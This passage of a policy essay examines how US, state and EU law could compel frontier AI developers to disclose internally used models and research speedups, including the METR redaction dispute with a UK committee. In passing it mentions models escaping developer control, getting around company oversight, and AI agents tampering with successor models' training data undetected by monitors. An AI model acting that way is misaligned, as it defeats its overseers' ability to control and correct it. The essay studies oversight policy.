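SB 53 comes closest to requiring ongoing disclosure about models used only inside a company. But most of its public reporting requirements apply only once a company deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A developer could therefore use a model in-house for years without publishing a report on it.

California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose these assessments publicly, but amendments removed that requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

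The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. SB 53 explicitly allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, but it has no such provision for the summaries. Legislators could therefore remain uninformed even if the company had told the state everything.

Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Outsiders can learn from the framework what the company says it is looking for, but not what it has found.

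Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This makes the missing material a shallow secret, one that outsiders know is being kept. But developers decide what to redact themselves, without needing an official's approval first.

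A developer that violates California's SB 53 faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a developer working for the Pentagon might have to withhold information that California would otherwise receive.

The biggest gap may be that the duty to report on internal use covers only "frontier models", meaning those above the 10^26 threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) discusses Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 stayed below that figure, even counting the later stages of training. Some of these models advanced the frontier. A company could come under SB 53 because of one very large model, yet owe California no summary about a smaller and more capable one.

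State officials must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, but a better measure is hard to find. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their trends in this score. It leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a law based on it could miss a large part of what makes a model useful for research.

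### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. California normally allows 15 days. The incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, so a report can concern a model that nobody outside the company has used. The public can't obtain the reports under New York's records law.

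Large developers must also register with New York State and publish a safety framework. *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state seems serious about enforcing the law, since its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit in November (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, EconoTimes, 2026). *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) identifies an existing platform that financial regulators could use to share confidential reports beyond New York.

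Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect in 2027. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual audits of frontier models by independent third parties. An auditor can more easily notice that a company's account is incomplete than an official who receives only the company's summary.

### Could Congress override the states?

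Congress could override state disclosure laws by passing a valid statute that conflicts with them. Supporters of an override argue that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules, but they have not yet persuaded Congress. *US Senate votes to stop proposal on statewide AI regulation* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

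Two drafts in Congress would override state laws. Stan reports that the Senate's draft would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The Senate talks had stalled by late September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election. California's law therefore remains in force, and New York is still preparing to enforce its own.

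If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them with something similar, California would lose its reports on internal use. No one in the federal government currently receives equivalent reports under a standing legal duty.

### An accord instead of a law

On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill for mandatory safety reviews. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate didn't vote on the bill's merits. Warner promised to keep trying, but the bill must be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January.

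On the same day, President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment.
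- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord covers internal models more directly than most of the laws do, because it applies while a model is still in training. A company that kept these promises couldn't stay ignorant of a dangerous ability by not testing for it. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to inform the government, legislators or the public.

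The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive said it was only "a start", and the text acknowledges that laws might eventually follow. A signatory that broke its promises while advertising that it kept them could face a claim under ordinary consumer law for misleading the public. But if it quietly dropped its promises, nobody could use the accord to make it keep them.

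### When disclosure takes a company's property

American disclosure laws must also comply with the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can apply to trade secrets.

Monsanto had to give its test data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get permission to sell pesticides. The court held that whether disclosing the data was a taking of Monsanto's property depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted it. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so publishing the data, or using it to help a competitor's application, could be a taking. After 1978 the law warned companies that the agency might disclose their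 data. Monsanto could accept this or stay out of the pesticide market, so disclosing data it submitted under the new law was not a taking.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court was less willing to treat market access as a fair exchange for disclosure. Massachusetts wanted cigarette makers to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and reserved the right to publish the lists if this could help public health. The court blocked the scheme as a taking of property, though its judges gave different reasons. Publication would have destroyed the value of the companies' long-secret recipes, and the state offered little in return except permission to keep selling a legal product.

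These cases are a bigger obstacle to publishing methods than to publishing results. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that companies can more easily claim protection for specific instructions than for general information, because general information gives rivals less to copy. A training recipe is much like a list of cigarette ingredients, but the size of a research speedup reveals far less.

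*Monsanto* also suggests that legislators should act early. Hattingh points out that AI regulation is too new for companies to claim a settled expectation of secrecy, but such expectations get stronger with time. A developer would have a better case against a law that forced it to disclose last year's research than against one that gave notice before the research began. Hattingh considers SB 53 and the RAISE Act even safer from legal challenge because they protect trade secrets and are meant to prevent mass deaths. However, the trade secret exemption also lets companies withhold information the public may need.

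### When disclosure is compelled speech

A law that requires a company to publish something compels it to speak, which can violate the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts apply three tests to such laws.

The most lenient test for compelled disclosure comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's purpose and not too burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this test.

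An intermediate test, which applies only to commercial speech such as advertising, requires that the law directly serve a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary. Laws that compel other speech normally have to pass strict scrutiny, which few do, since it requires a compelling interest and a law that fits it closely.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made it harder for governments to rely on the lenient *Zauderer* test. California required pregnancy centres, including ones that opposed abortion, to post notices about services such as free or low-cost abortions. The court refused to apply the test, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies have since argued, with some success, that many other kinds of disclosure are controversial too. Courts have struck down mandatory cancer warnings for certain chemicals because scientists disagreed about the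 risk.

The main test of these rules for AI is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that he still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

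The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal over California's training-data disclosure law on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in effect. A brief filed in support of California in *XAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) urges the court to apply the *Zauderer* precedent. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling could nullify other transparency laws.

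A law requiring disclosures about internal models could be harder to defend than AB 2013. Judge Bernal treated AB 2013's training-data summaries as commercial speech because customers could use them when choosing a model. Nobody outside the developer can buy its internal model, so a court might decide that a report about it isn't commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. The state could reply that the same company sells other models, or that preventing disasters is a compelling state interest.

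A law that requires companies to report only to the state, in confidence, may still violate the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online businesses assess how their products might harm children, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential, because the law required companies to give opinions about harmful content. SB 53's risk assessments also involve opinions, but about how likely a model is to cause a disaster rather than which content is harmful to children.

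Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements and to connect those facts to products where possible. For research speedups, this would favour asking for benchmark scores and the dates when employees began using each model. A single estimate of the speedup is more useful to a busy legislator, but it is so uncertain that a company could easily argue that it is an opinion, not a fact.

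### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives officials much stronger tools, but mainly for models that reach the market. It covers general-purpose models and adds duties for those with systemic risk, which normally include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one the American states use, so the Act would cover many of the models that the state laws miss.

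Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can request documents from a company and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The company may have to provide access to the model and its source code. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing or giving misleading answers.

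Officials and experts who receive the information must protect trade secrets and source code, so the public may see very little of it. But an evaluator with access to a model can check the company's claims. None of the American disclosure laws clearly allows officials to do this.

The Act's definition of systemic risk is also broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk. It includes serious foreseeable harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that let its owner manipulate elections might pose a systemic risk even if it caused no deaths or property damage.

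Most internal models probably still fall outside the Act. It generally doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes a company's own model used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others, if people's rights are unaffected. A developer could argue that a model used only for research qualifies. The Commission could answer that the model is essential to the products it helps to build, or that secretly using it against public institutions would affect people's rights. The text allows both arguments. A developer that sells nothing in Europe would find it much easier to avoid the Act.

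### A speedup with no catastrophic risk

Suppose an AI model triples the pace of a developer's research, and the developer uses the model only internally. The model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, it has never escaped control, and the developer has no reason to expect the kind of disaster defined in SB 53. The directors say nothing because they want to secure their lead before legislators can react.

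| Source of legal power | Must the company report the speedup unasked? | Could officials obtain it by asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | No, since January 2025 | Probably, if they can show a link to defence |
| Congressional subpoena | No | Yes, perhaps after a court fight |
| FTC special report | No | Yes |
| Securities law | Only if the company is listed and a rule requires disclosure | Yes, in an investigation |
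| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Only while investigating a suspected violation |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Doubtful while the model stays internal |

No American law creates a standing duty to report a large research speedup as such. SB 53 and the RAISE Act focus on whether a model might cause a catastrophe, so a company can comply truthfully without mentioning the speedup. Securities law might require disclosure, but only if the company is publicly traded and the speedup matters to investors. A privately owned developer could lawfully keep the speedup from the public indefinitely.

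The legal powers to question developers are broad enough to cover the speedup, but officials have to choose to use them. Congress has an obvious question to ask Anthropic because of METR's report. It has less information on which to base questions for a developer that has never let in an outside assessor. Legislators could get around this by asking every frontier developer the same questions at regular intervals, without waiting for a reason to suspect one of them. That would depend on new committee chairs or commissioners caring as much about the subject as their predecessors.

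Companies can also volunteer the information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. This suggests that regular reporting is practical, at least for one large developer. But Anthropic chose the measurements, and no law requires it to keep publishing them if the results become inconvenient.

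## Who should be told, and how much

A legislature that wanted developers to report on their internal models would have to decide what they must reveal and to whom. Arguments about disclosure often treat these as one question. But a company may be willing to show an inspector its test scores even if it will never publish its training methods. Others may publish a great deal and still keep inspectors out.

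### Four facts and four audiences

The table combines four things a developer could reveal with four audiences. Each row adds to the one above it, so an audience that learns how capable a model is also knows that it exists. Each cell gives three rough judgements, in this order: how far the disclosure addresses the complaint about power, how far it addresses the complaint about ignorance, and how much it harms the company or national security.

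The table is based on the assumptions that the evaluator is not allowed to tell anyone, that the regulator and the legislature are told in confidence, and that both could restrain the company if they wanted to.

| What the audience learns | Evaluator | Regulator | Legislature | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That an internal model exists | No / no / very low | Slightly / no / very low | Slightly / slightly / very low | Slightly / slightly / low |
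| Also how capable it is | No / no / low | Partly / no / low | Partly / partly / low | Partly / mostly / moderate |
| Also how much it speeds up research | No / no / low | Partly / no / low | Mostly / partly / moderate | Mostly / almost fully / moderate |
| Also how the company made it | No / no / moderate | Partly / no / moderate | Mostly / partly / high | Mostly / almost fully / very high |

An evaluator who must keep her findings confidential can't restrain the company or inform legislators and voters, however much she sees. A regulator can restrain the company, but citizens can't tell whether the regulator is doing so.

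Revealing how the company made the model would do the most harm and add nothing to legitimacy, so the debate should be about disclosing what the model can do and how much it speeds up research. If publishing that information would help foreign spies, a legislature could still receive it in private.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed an outline for a federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives it five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

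1. A developer assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and publishes serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a model's release and also its training or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.
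4. A developer waits, at first for 60 to 90 days, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. A developer may not train or deploy a model beyond certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei wrote these principles to make AI safer, and their strengths are different as answers to the complaints about legitimacy. Government testing best addresses the complaint about power, because it lets someone outside the company examine an internal model and forbid its use. It belongs under the regulator in the table. The waiting period and the capability thresholds would restrain developers but inform no one, since a company could wait 90 days without disclosing it.

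The public would get the least. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the wording, and the only things the quoted text requires a company to publish are its serious incidents. People would learn what had gone wrong with a model, but not necessarily what it could do.

### What Anthropic has done without a law

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to its internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

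Amodei announced further steps in November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. The company has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards catch up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

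The company gives something up by taking these steps. But according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them whenever it likes. A republican would say the public still depends on the company's goodwill.

The release pause may even increase the secrecy. While it lasts, Anthropic can train a better model, wait two weeks and then use it to develop the next one before ordinary customers have seen it. This is less worrying because Anthropic announced the pause. A British member of parliament tabled a question about it the same day.

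Two weeks is also very short for a legislature. In late 2026 a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for evidence about its research speedup. The company took a week to refuse, and the committee gave it another week to answer a narrower request. A 14-day wait starting from the committee's first letter would have ended the day the second answer was due.

A longer wait would help only moderately. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Legislators could use that time only if someone had told them what was coming.

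### Mowshowitz's criticisms

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, first objects that Amodei doesn't argue for his most important claim, that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe this because otherwise he could not justify what Anthropic is doing.

This is mainly a dispute about safety, but it also matters for legitimacy. Anthropic is taking a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it, so it owes them reasons they can examine. An assertion that the risk is manageable gives them nothing to examine, even if it is true.

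Mowshowitz's other main objection is to the "race to the top", Amodei's idea that a responsible company can push its competitors to behave better. Amodei admits that this works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards good practice and one towards superintelligence, and drawing others into both. He considers even Anthropic's best practice badly inadequate and points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

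The race to the top is in effect a public justification for having a capability lead. It easily passes Kant's test, since the company wants everyone to hear it. But the wrong people enforce it. Amodei explains that recruits who choose Anthropic for some good practice tell the companies they turned down about it, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. That makes developers answer to a few thousand sought-after engineers, who have no particular reason to care whether a legislature knows about an internal model.

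Amodei wants a federal law to be mostly a floor, so that states can go further, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. Both provisions help with legitimacy, because a developer that had won over the federal government would still have to deal with fifty state legislatures and the courts.

### Release it first

Patel accepts the waiting period but wants the public to be able to use the model during that time. Under his amendment, no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days.

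His reasons are that public use would help developers find and correct bad behaviour, reduce the pressure to race, alert the public and governments, and keep the leading company from concentrating power in its own hands.

The last two reasons are about legitimacy. Patel's rule addresses the complaint about ignorance better than anything in Amodei's outline. A parliament planning pensions would learn more from watching offices use a model for three months than from any report.

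One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already believe this about their companies' best models. They fear that a determined user could trick such a model into helping with a biological weapon, and that monitoring systems would not detect it.

Patel answers that a company with monitoring this poor should be even more afraid to let the model build its successor. If the monitors can't catch one user making a weapon, they can't be trusted to catch a swarm of AI agents tampering with the next model's training data. He compares the company to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. He would allow companies to delay release while they build safeguards, and to make the public version refuse to do advanced AI research.

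His answer is effective against a company that distrusts its own model, but less so when the danger comes from the users. A perfectly obedient model that can find weaknesses in encryption is dangerous if anyone in the world can use it, and much less so if only a hundred vetted employees can, because a company can watch a hundred people far more closely than a hundred million.

The safeguards also limit what the public learns from the rule. If the public version refuses to attack networks or do AI research, people can't see how good the model is at either, and these are the abilities most likely to give its owner power. The rule also restricts only the use of an unreleased model to build another model, so a company could keep a model from the public forever and use it to influence elections.

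A weaker rule might keep most of the benefit. The developer could withhold the model, but an outside body would have to publish the model's test results, including those for hacking and AI research, 90 days before the model could help build its successor. Legislators would still get notice without strangers getting access to the model. But the results would make less of an impression, because people take an ability more seriously once they have tried it themselves. Patel could also fairly object that a company would have more influence over a set of tests than over what millions of users find out.

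### When the company edits the evaluator's report

METR saw the evidence for Anthropic's research speedup, but Anthropic decided how much of it METR could publish. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. That judgement matters a great deal, because a legislature might reasonably ignore a speedup at the low end of METR's range and hold emergency hearings about one at the high end.

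The Commons committee on business and science asked for the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White repeats the company's worry about helping other developers, but accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

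The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for the report in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said this was no reason to withhold it from a committee whose job is to judge the risks to the country.

Byrne has the stronger argument, because the reason in Anthropic's letter concerns other developers and the committee is not a developer. Anthropic could have given a stronger reason. If it shows the report to one foreign parliament, it will struggle to refuse the next twenty, and with that many readers a leak becomes likely.

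The committee may not need the whole report. Its members already know that the speedup exists and roughly how large it is, and the letter says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. But they can't check whether the company removed only what would help rivals. One technical adviser could read both versions on Anthropic's premises and tell the committee whether the redactions were fair.

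A company's past restraint is little reassurance, because a right to redact may do no harm for months and then keep legislators from the facts they most need. METR's terms for an October review of another part of Anthropic's risk report let the company veto the whole review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that it redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four developers, also lost almost nothing important to redaction. The heavy redactions came in November, when the subject was the research speedup.

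### When an agency knows and the legislature doesn't

In a written answer on 3 December, a Foreign Office minister said that Britain's AI Security Institute tests the world's most capable models before their developers deploy them (UK Parliament's *USA*, 2026). One part of the British state therefore examines frontier models while a developer refuses to give evidence to another part, the committee. The institute may not have seen that evidence either, and testing before deployment can miss a model that its developer never plans to deploy.

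A legislator who asks ministers instead may learn little, as in the same answer. The question was whether the Foreign Secretary had talked to his American counterparts about Anthropic's release pause and about proposals to let the US government halt dangerous AI development. The minister mentioned regular contact and a G7 meeting but didn't say whether either subject had come up.

Telling an executive agency is often sensible. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption, a few officials could start preparing repairs before attackers heard about the flaws. The agency may also have powers that no evaluator has.

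But an agency that learns the secret can come to have its own reasons to keep it. Suppose a developer tells a president's office that its model can sway voters better than any campaign can. The office could forbid the company to use the model. It could also ask for a demonstration before the next election, and it would have no reason to tell the opposition. In that case, both the company and the office would have the concealed power, and citizens would be worse off than before the disclosure.

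Amodei sees part of this danger and wants a well-defined process for any decision to block a model, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of measuring these risks is so immature. He would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

They may both be right, since a judgement can be contested without being secret. An agency could tell the legislature each quarter how many internal models it had examined or blocked and what kinds of danger it had found. This second-order disclosure would let legislators ask for the rest in private.

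Legislators who learn in a confidential briefing that a model is dangerous can vote for a law to control it, but they can't tell voters why the law is needed. Confidentiality is therefore easiest to justify for technical details, or for a fixed period such as the time it takes to repair a network, and much harder to justify for the fact that a company has a particular capability.

### Can trust stand in for knowledge?

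Anthropic wants evaluators to see the evidence it won't publish and report their conclusions to everyone else. Shareholders already rely on auditors in this way, and most voters rely on others to count the ballots. Citizens could likewise learn about a developer's power from someone they have good reason to trust. But the reasons for trusting that person have to be public, or citizens are still taking the company's word indirectly.

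Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why outsiders need more than an evaluator's conclusions. If an evaluator investigates a company and reports only an overall verdict, nobody else can tell whether the investigation was any good, and companies could get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants them to see enough evidence to make the difficult judgements themselves. Outside scientists would also make those judgements differently from company staff, because a catastrophe would harm them too and they gain much less from faster development.

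METR's November report on Anthropic falls well short of what Cotra described in September. METR lists what it had to leave out, which shows readers where the gaps are but doesn't let them form their own view.

Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, thinks METR should not be playing this role at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people whose books she was checking.

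METR's record is better than this suggests, because it has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports more than once. It also doesn't depend on Anthropic for money, having raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But Gyges is right about the access, since METR was candid about Anthropic with Anthropic's permission. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors because it dislikes their report.

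An intermediary that could substitute for public knowledge would therefore need a legal right of access to the developer. An agency or a court would choose it, since a company that can choose among several evaluators will be tempted to pick the most lenient. Its staff would hold no shares in the developer and would follow rules on personal ties similar to those for accountants, though such rules may be hard to apply in a field where most experts know each other.

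It would also need the right to publish, without the company's consent, that an internal model exists, roughly how capable it is, and how much it speeds up research. The company could ask for redactions to protect its methods, but someone else would have to decide whether to grant them. This could be a judge with a technical adviser, since judges already decide which trade secrets a court file may reveal.

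Even then, the evaluator could address only the complaint about ignorance, because a regulator or legislature would still have to restrain the developer.
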